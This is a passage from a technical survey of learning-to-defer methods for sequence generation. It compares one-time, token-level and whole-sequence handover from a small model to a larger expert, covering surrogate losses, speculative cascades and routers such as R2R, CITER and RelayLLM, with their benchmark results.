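| 1 (Gurobi plans everything) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
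| 26 (Gurobi plans the second half) | 1.04 | 0.10 | 1.14 | 0.11 |
| 51 (network plans everything) | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

If $\psi$ counts errors, the surrogate at each of the three points is the point's cost minus 1.09, which gives 0.11, 0.05 and 0.16. With cross-entropy, the best softmax shares are 0.31, 0.69 and 0.

With the two-stage surrogate of Mao and colleagues, the best shares would be 0.333, 0.341 and 0.326, because its weights include the length that all three routes have in common. Subtracting each cost from the largest one removes this shared length. However, if one cost is much larger than the rest, the other points still get nearly equal weights. For example, costs of 1, 2 and 100 would give weights of 99, 98 and 0.

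Rayan and Tewari prove that this surrogate is Bayes-consistent for a frozen predictor if the costs have an upper limit, $\psi$ is cross-entropy or one minus the softmax share, and at least two points differ in cost by more than some $\Delta>0$. They add the last condition because all the weights are zero when all the costs are equal. But in that case every choice is equally good, so the system loses nothing by choosing badly. The argument that removed $\underline c$ from the token-level bound removes $\Delta$ here. With $|J|$ allowed points, the excess deferral loss is at most

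$$\Lambda\,\Gamma(t/\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda=(|J|-1)(\bar C+\bar l).$$

### Why allowing every position can hurt

Allowing more handover points can only improve the ideal rule, but it makes the rule harder to learn. Moving the handover by one city changes the fee by 0.004 and usually leaves the route nearly the same, so neighbouring points have almost equal costs. A rule with 51 scores has to learn these small differences, while a rule with three scores can use the same data to learn large ones. Rayan and Tewari compare this to ordinary deferral with many experts, where accuracy tends to level off as the number of experts grows. In their summarisation experiment, a rule with four allowed points did better than one with all 21.

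Their learning bound reflects the problem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess surrogate loss after training on $n$ cases, relative to the best rule in the class, is at most

$$2\sqrt2\,\rho\,Q\sum_{j\in J}\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G_j)+u\,Q\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}},\qquad Q=2\Lambda.$$

Here $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G_j)$ measures the complexity of the functions that can score point $j$, $\rho$ limits how fast $\psi$ can change, and $u$ is the largest value of $\psi$. Going from 5 points to 21 multiplies $Q$ by five. The sum in the first term also gains 16 terms, so the first term grows 21-fold if all the classes $\mathcal G_j$ are equally complex. Since complexity usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, undoing that growth would take 441 times as many training cases. The corresponding bound for token-level deferral averages over positions, so it doesn't grow with the length of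 the sequence in this way.

Extra points also require more expert work to build the training data, because the expert has to complete each training case from every allowed point. For 2,400 articles with 20-token summaries, allowing every position requires 48,000 completions. Allowing four points requires 7,200 if one of them is the point where the model writes everything, since that one needs no completion.

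Letting the system hand over only at widely spaced points loses little if the expert is reliable. For example, if the fee is 0.01 per token and the system can hand over only at every fifth token, it may have to hand over up to four tokens too early, which adds at most 0.04 to the fee.

### Thresholds on the small model's confidence

A system can also make token-level decisions with a rule that needs no training. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) derives such rules from the usual comparison of conditional risks. At a given prefix, the system should defer if the small model's risk exceeds the large model's by more than the fee $\alpha$. These risks are unknown, so the rules estimate them from the small model's next-token distribution $q$ and the large model's next-token distribution $p$.

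The simplest rule ignores the large model and treats deferral as abstention at a constant cost. If a wrong token costs 1, the small model's estimated loss is one minus its highest token probability, and the system defers when

$$1-\max_v q(v)>\alpha.$$

If the loss is instead the negative log-probability of the true token, the estimated loss is the entropy $-\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)$, and the system defers when the entropy is high. R-Stitch, one of the methods that Fu and colleagues test, also uses entropy to decide when to switch back, so the large model keeps writing until its entropy is low.

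The two losses can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose that at one position the small model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. At another, it gives one token 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly over 40 others. The estimated error rate is higher at the first position (0.5 versus 0.4), but the entropy is higher at the second (2.15 versus 0.69). A limit of 0.45 on the error rate defers only the first position, and a limit of 1 on the entropy defers only the second.

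Either threshold can waste deferrals when both models have low confidence. The first word of a summary often has many good alternatives, so the top probabilities might be 0.30 for the small model and 0.32 for the large one. With $\alpha=0.5$, the system defers for an expected gain of only 0.02. At another position, the top probabilities might be 0.55 and 0.95, and the system would keep the small model's token even though deferring has an expected gain of 0.40.

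### Comparing both models' distributions

A rule that uses both models avoids this mistake. With a loss of 1 for a wrong token, it defers when

$$\max_v q(v)<\max_v p(v)-\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the rule keeps the summary's first word and defers the second token in that example. For log loss, it defers when the small model's entropy exceeds the large model's by more than $\alpha$. But computing $p$ requires running the large model at every token, which deferral was meant to avoid.

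Narasimhan and colleagues reduce the delay by borrowing from speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a large model. The small model drafts a block of, say, five tokens, and the large model computes its probabilities for all of them in one parallel pass. Ordinary speculative decoding accepts a drafted token $v$ with probability $\min(1,p(v)/q(v))$. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the block and draws a replacement in proportion to $\max(0,p-q)$. The output has exactly the large model's distribution.

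Matching the large model can be unnecessary. *Speculative cascades* (Narasimhan and Menon, 2025) gives the example of the question "Who is Buzz Aldrin?", where the small model's answer starts with "Buzz" and the large model's with "Edwin". Both answers are good, but a strict token-by-token check rejects the small model's draft at the first word. A speculative cascade instead applies a deferral rule to each drafted token. The system accepts the token if the rule keeps the small model, and puts it through the usual acceptance test against $p$ if the rule defers.

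Deferring therefore doesn't always change the token. Suppose $q$ is 0.5 for "Black", 0.4 for "Swiss" and 0.1 for a third word, and $p$ is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the system defers, it always accepts a drafted "Black" and accepts a drafted "Swiss" half the time, so it rejects 20% of drafts. In general the rejection rate after deferring is the total variation distance

$$D(p,q)=\sum_v\max(0,p(v)-q(v)).$$

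Rejections are what slow the system down, so Narasimhan and colleagues charge $\alpha D(p,q)$ for deferring instead of a constant fee. Their estimated rule defers when

$$\max_v q(v)<\max_v p(v)-\alpha D(p,q).$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the system defers in this example because the difference in confidence is 0.2 and the charge is 0.1. Now suppose $q$ is 0.3 for "Black" and 0.6 for "Swiss", while $p$ is 0.8 and 0.1. The difference in confidence is still 0.2, but $D$ is 0.5, so the charge is 0.25 and the system keeps the small model's token, which is probably "Swiss".

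That is a bad decision if the large model's probabilities are correct, because the small model's top choice is then wrong 90% of the time and the large model's only 20%. Deferring has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, compared with 0.9 for keeping the small model's choice. The rule fails because it estimates the small model's error from the small model's own confidence. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the excess loss is at most the largest error in any of $q$'s probabilities plus the largest error in any of $p$'s. Here that bound is 0.5, and the actual excess is 0.45. More data for the deferral rule cannot reduce this error, because the rule's only trainable parameter is the threshold. A trained rule can learn that the small model is overconfident about certain places.

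One of their variants uses only the large model's probabilities and rejects a drafted token $v$ if $p(v)<(1-\alpha)\max_{v'}p(v')$. With $\alpha=0.5$, "Swiss" would need a probability of at least 0.4 and has only 0.1, so the system replaces it. The variant also rejects poor tokens that the small model samples at random, which a comparison of top probabilities can miss. It works well when the large model is more accurate throughout, but it cannot detect where the small model is more accurate.

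### The cost of using the large model at every token

Rayan and Tewari object that comparing both models at each position takes many expensive expert queries. Their rule learns the expert's costs during training and afterwards consults the expert only when it defers. Parallel scoring partly addresses this objection by reducing the number of passes through the large model. With blocks of five, each pass yields up to six tokens, so a 100-token answer needs at least 17 passes instead of 100. But the large model still processes every token, including drafts the system later discards. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that the total computation is higher than in a cascade that calls the large model only when it defers.

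The difference is smaller than the number of deferrals suggests. Before a large language model can write the 90th token, it has to process the 89 before it, whichever model wrote them. If a system defers five tokens out of 100 and the last is the 90th, the large model writes five tokens but also has to read the 85 that the small model wrote before that point. Reading a block in parallel is much faster than writing it token by token, but it still takes time. Narasimhan and colleagues let the small model in their ordinary token-level cascade write at most ten tokens before calling the large one, because reading a long prefix all at once caused a delay.

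A constant deferral cost per token is therefore only an approximation, since the real cost depends on how much text the small model has written since the last call. Switching models also causes delays. Fu and colleagues point out that a request often reaches the large model while it is processing a batch of other requests, and then has to wait. Their software groups requests for the same model and runs the models independently, which gave 2 to 64 times the throughput of existing implementations. Trained token-level rules are also hard to combine with speculative decoding. *RelayGen* (2026), using R2R as an example, explains that such rules often call the large model for one token at a time, while speculative decoding saves most when the large model can check long drafts.

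Rules that compare distributions also work only when the system can read the expert's token probabilities. A commercial model may not provide them, and a human translator has none. For such experts, the system has to use past answers to learn when asking is worthwhile.

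## Do token-by-token decisions give better sequences?

A token-level deferral rule picks the option with the lower cost for the next token. That token becomes part of the prefix for all later ones, so the choice can raise the cost of the rest of the sequence. Suppose the first token of a two-token sequence costs 0.3 if the model writes it and 0.4, including the fee, if the expert does. The rule picks the model, but the cost of the second token depends on who wrote the first.

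| First token | Second token | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 0.3 | Model, 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Model, 0.3 | Expert, 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expert, 0.4 | Model, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expert, 0.4 | Expert, 0.5 | 0.9 |

A rule that considers only the next token keeps the model's first token, because 0.3 is less than 0.4, and then defers the second, because 0.6 is less than 0.9, for a total of 0.9. Deferring the first token and keeping the second would total only 0.5. One-time deferral can't return to the model for the second token, because the expert writes everything after the handover, so its best total is also 0.9.

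The next-token rule can even do worse than deferring the whole sequence. If the expert's second token cost 0.2 instead of 0.5 after its own first token, deferring the whole sequence would cost 0.6, while the next-token rule would still cost 0.9. In object detection, ideal separate rules for the label and the box never had a higher expected total loss than a joint rule, excluding fees. That result assumed that the choice for one part doesn't change the losses on the other.

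### What consistency means for a sequence

The consistency theorem for token-level deferral in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* does not rule out this problem. For each input, the proof fixes one series of prefixes, weights the positions equally, and compares the rule with the best decisions at those prefixes. In the example, once the model has written the first token, the best decisions at the prefixes reached have costs of 0.3 and 0.6. The next-token rule makes those decisions, so its excess loss is zero. Consistency here means that the rule learns to pick the lower-cost option for the next token at each prefix, which does not guarantee the lowest cost for the finished sequence.

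The theorem would fail if each rule were instead judged on the prefixes it produces. Suppose the first token costs the same from either source. The two options for the second token cost 1 and 0.1 after the model's token, and both cost 0.2 after the expert's. Starting with the model's token is better because the second token can then cost 0.1 instead of 0.2. But the lowest value of the logistic surrogate for the second token is 0.34 after the model's token and 0.28 after the expert's, so minimising the surrogate over the whole sequence would lead to starting with the expert's token.

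The remedy is to use each option's long-run cost, which is the cost of the next token plus the lowest cost of everything after it. In the first example, this is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 for the model's first token and 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for the expert's. With these costs as weights, the logistic surrogate's best score for the first token is $\ln(0.9/0.5)\approx0.59$, so the system defers. Computing these costs backwards from the last token gives the best sequence, but they are hard to obtain. The model and the expert can divide a 20-token summary between them in about a million ways, and the number doubles with each extra token.

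*Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss from using long-run values to choose each token when several language models write one answer together. If at every prefix some model's next token has a long-run value within $\Delta$ of the best, then choosing by that value loses at most $T\Delta$ over $T$ tokens. For this bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 on a 2,000-token answer, $\Delta$ must be at most 0.00005.

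The condition covers every prefix, including those that never occur in training. Xiong and colleagues also prove that a weaker condition, covering only good prefixes, is not enough for a router that has access only to the optimal values. Even if some mixture of the models is nearly optimal, no such router is guaranteed to find it. The optimal value of a prefix assumes ideal tokens from there on, which the available models may be unable to produce.

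### Routes and summaries

Rayan and Tewari tested partial deferral on two tasks. In the first, a neural network called a pointer network plans a route through 50 random cities, and Gurobi is the expert. In the second, the language model t5-small summarises news articles in at most 20 tokens, and the larger t5-base is the expert. For each method, they plotted the loss against the number of tokens deferred and measured the area under the curve. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced this area compared with random deferral, with standard deviations over five runs of 100 test cases.

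| Method | Routes | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, best confidence score | 6.2 ± 2.1 | 0.4 ± 3.5 |
| Whole, learned | −0.6 ± 2.0 | −0.1 ± 3.8 |
| One-time, best confidence score | −4.4 ± 3.6 | −1.5 ± 2.1 |
| One-time, learned | 11.5 ± 2.4 | 2.4 ± 4.0 |
| Token-level, best confidence score | – | 5.5 ± 1.0 |
| Token-level, learned | – | 7.6 ± 0.9 |
| Upper limit | 100 | 15.5 ± 1.5 |

The upper limit is the result for a hypothetical rule that produces the best possible output no matter how few tokens it defers. No real rule can reach it, because a system that defers nothing can only return the model's own output.

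In the routing test, learned one-time deferral improved on random deferral by nearly twice as much as the best whole-deferral method. The reported result is for the best of ten sets of handover points, which could overstate the improvement, but every set with 20 or more points gave an improvement between 10.7% and 11.5%. With five points, the improvement fell to 6.1%, about the same as for whole deferral. Allowing a handover at all 51 points barely worsened the result, unlike in the summarisation test. The comparison is based on the number of cities that Gurobi plans, not its running time, so it doesn't show how much computation the partial handovers save.

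For summaries, the evidence for one-time deferral is stronger than it looks in the table. The appendix gives the same average area for this method but reports the improvement as 2.5% with a standard deviation of only 0.8. The gain is still small, and token-level deferral did much better. Simple thresholds on the small model's confidence achieved about 70% of the learned rule's improvement, so most of that improvement seems to come from deferring single tokens rather than from learning which ones to defer.

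The token-level and whole-deferral results are not fully comparable. Rayan and Tewari trained and tested the token-level rule only on articles whose summaries had fewer than 15 words, while the one-time rule's data included summaries of up to 20. The token-level rule was also a much larger network, with three layers of 128 units instead of one layer of 8. The horizontal axis counts only the tokens the expert writes, not the calls to the expert. Five deferred tokens scattered over a summary can take five calls, whereas whole deferral takes one.

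The printed theorem also doesn't cover the summarisation test, because the expert's cost can be zero. The tighter bound allows zero costs, but it too takes the prefixes as given.

One of the paper's ablations tested how much the prefixes matter by training the rule with teacher forcing, a common method for sequence models. Here, teacher forcing means building each training prefix from the correct earlier decisions instead of the rule's own, so the rule is never trained on the prefixes that its mistakes produce. The improvement on summaries was 6.5% with teacher forcing and 7.7% without it. A learned rule without a recurrent network, which carries information from one token to the next, reached only 4.1% and did worse than the confidence thresholds.

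All the summary results use ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that a summary shares with a reference. It ignores word order, so "The bank sued the minister" and "The minister sued the bank" get the same score. It also gives no credit for a correct synonym, and it may not penalize a sentence that begins in one model's construction and ends in another's. The training loss also ignores word order, since it accepts a reference word in any position. The main risk of letting two models write one sentence is broken grammar or a changed meaning, so the experiment may miss much of the harm that partial deferral can do.

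### How far ahead the training target looks

Recent routers for language models differ in how much of the later text their training takes into account. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied two DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Given the same prefix, the two models chose different next tokens only 11% of the time, but their final answers differed on 45% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, because small early differences led to different lines of reasoning.

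Many of the differing tokens are harmless, such as "let us" instead of "let's". To find those that matter, R2R has the large model finish the sentence twice, once from its own token and once from the small model's. A third model then judges whether the two sentences differ in meaning. This process marks 4.9% of tokens as divergent, and a network with 56 million parameters learns to recognise them from the small model's output. During generation, the system uses the large model's token wherever the network predicts that the small model's token is likely to be divergent.

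Continuing to the end of the answer would give a stronger guarantee, because the system would keep a token only if the large model could still finish equally well from there. But this would take a lot of computation for millions of tokens, and Fu and colleagues expected the distant effects of one token to be too hard for the network to learn. To check the sentence-level labels, they applied them directly to 17 AIME problems that the large model could solve. The mixed system solved 16, with the large model writing 3% of the tokens.

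They also trained the network to defer every token on which the models differ, which is closer to a next-token loss. Accuracy on AIME fell from 55% to 40%, even though the system used the large model for slightly more tokens (14.4% instead of 12.4%). This is direct evidence that the training target should reflect how a token affects what follows.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CITER*, look further ahead, but only for some tokens. They pair Qwen2 models with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and label each position in a reference answer as follows:

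1. If the small model predicts the reference token, the small model should write it.
2. If only the large model predicts it, the large model should.
3. If neither does, the system takes the small model's token and completes the answer with the current router. The small model should write the token if the final answer is right, and the large model should if it is wrong.

The first two cases cover 80 to 90% of tokens, so most labels still depend on the next token alone. In the second case, a harmless difference counts against the small model, a mistake that R2R avoids.

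Zheng and colleagues compared the full method with a version that always assigns the third case to the small model. Across five datasets, the full method moved up to 42% less data during computation at the same accuracy, and its accuracy was up to 23% higher when both moved the same amount. These differences show that the labels in the third case matter, but the simpler version keeps the small model's token even when it leads to a wrong answer. Assigning all those tokens to the large model would have been a harder test.

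In *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the training reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and on how much of the text the large model wrote. The small model can write a command that asks the large model for a chosen number of tokens, and then continues from them. This is the option that Rayan and Tewari left to future work. In the simpler version, reinforcement learning gives each answer a reward of

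$$\mathbb 1\{\text{final answer correct}\}-\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of tokens that the large model wrote. A second version gives a bonus for solving a problem alone where that is possible, and a penalty for not asking when only attempts with help succeed.

On six sets of mathematics problems, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 42.5% accuracy, and a large model with 8 billion averaged 54.1%. With the second version of the reward, the two models together averaged 49.5%, and the large model produced 1.07% of the tokens. A router trained by the CITER method reached 46.8%, with 1.34% of the tokens from the large model.

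The comparison with CITER does not isolate the effect of the training target, because Huang and colleagues also train the small model. Ordinary reinforcement learning without help raised its accuracy to 44.1%, and the model trained to ask for help beat the baselines on easier problems even when no help was available. Some of the gain therefore comes from a better small model. RelayLLM trains the small model and its deferral rule jointly, and the experiments do not show how well the rule would work with a frozen small model.

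FusionRoute, by Xiong and colleagues, combines specialised models of equal size. Its router first learns from reference answers which model to use at each token, training only on positions where the models disagree. It then learns from preferences between whole responses to add its own token scores to those of the chosen model. Adding scores resembles correcting an expert's answer in regression, and it can help where every model would choose a poor token. With models from the Llama-3 family, FusionRoute's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 0.566, compared with 0.512 for the best single specialist and 0.536 for one model given the same training. Removing the added scores lowered accuracy on nearly all the benchmarks.

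### Comparisons with whole deferral

On AIME, graduate-level science questions and programming tasks, R2R averaged 46% accuracy, compared with 10% for the small model and 50% for the large one. It used the large model for 11 to 15% of tokens and activated an average of 5.6 billion parameters per token. Four routers that send each question entirely to one model reached 20 to 21% accuracy with about 7 billion active parameters, and 29 to 31% with about 14 billion.

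Those routers are a weak baseline because they do no better than chance. Given the average answer lengths, sending questions to the large model at random would yield about 21% and 32% at the same two sizes. The routers come from RouteLLM, which trains them on people's preferences between answers. Those preferences may be a poor guide to which of these problems the small model can solve.

A better router for whole questions would still have trouble matching R2R. The small model solves only 10% of the questions, so even a perfect router would have to send at least 36% of them to the large model to reach 46%. At average answer lengths, this would take about 220 units of compute (thousands of tokens times billions of active parameters, as the paper measures it), compared with 103 for R2R. The gap would be smaller if the questions that the large model can solve have shorter answers than average,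 which they may. But the calculation suggests that token-level deferral has an advantage here, because most tokens in a hard solution are easy.

Zheng and colleagues also report that token-level routing cost up to 30% less than RouteLLM at the same accuracy, or was up to 12% more accurate at the same cost. The experiments with RelayLLM provide less evidence about whole deferral, because they compare RelayLLM with sending questions at random. RelayLLM's simpler reward also gives no incentive to defer a whole answer. If the large model writes everything, $\rho$ is 1, and the reward is zero even for a correct answer.

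Some of Xiong and colleagues' results favour choosing whole answers. In one baseline, every specialist writes a full answer and a separate reward model picks the best. In another, called Collab, a reward model helps choose among the specialists' candidates for each token. With small models from the Gemma-2 family, choosing whole answers gave an average accuracy of 0.408, compared with 0.360 for Collab. With the larger Llama-3 models, Collab did better, at 0.502 compared with 0.466, but both methods did worse than the best single specialist. Neither baseline is a deferral system, because all the models must work on every question. The Gemma-2 result shows that a poor token-level rule can be worse than no mixing. FusionRoute did better than both baselines in both families.

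Whole deferral also has the practical advantage that a server handling several requests at once can use standard software, because each answer stays with one model. *TokenRouter* (Fu et al.) measured how many tokens per second four token-level routers produced with four simultaneous requests. Each router used the models from its original paper.

| Router | Large model alone | Router, original code | Router, TokenRouter |
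|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | 145 | 90 | 245 |
| CITER | 124 | 17 | 149 |
| Co-LLM | 135 | 3 | 76 |
| R-Stitch | 150 | not released | 141 |

With the original code, all three available routers were slower under load than the large model alone. R2R was faster with a single request, producing 55 tokens per second compared with the large model's 40, and the speed advantage in the R2R paper comes from tests of that kind. The new software made R2R and CITER faster than the large model under load, but Co-LLM and R-Stitch still produced fewer tokens per second. Users would still have waited less with all four routers, partly because some of the routed answers were shorter. An answer took 151 seconds on average with R-Stitch, compared with 361 with the large model alone.
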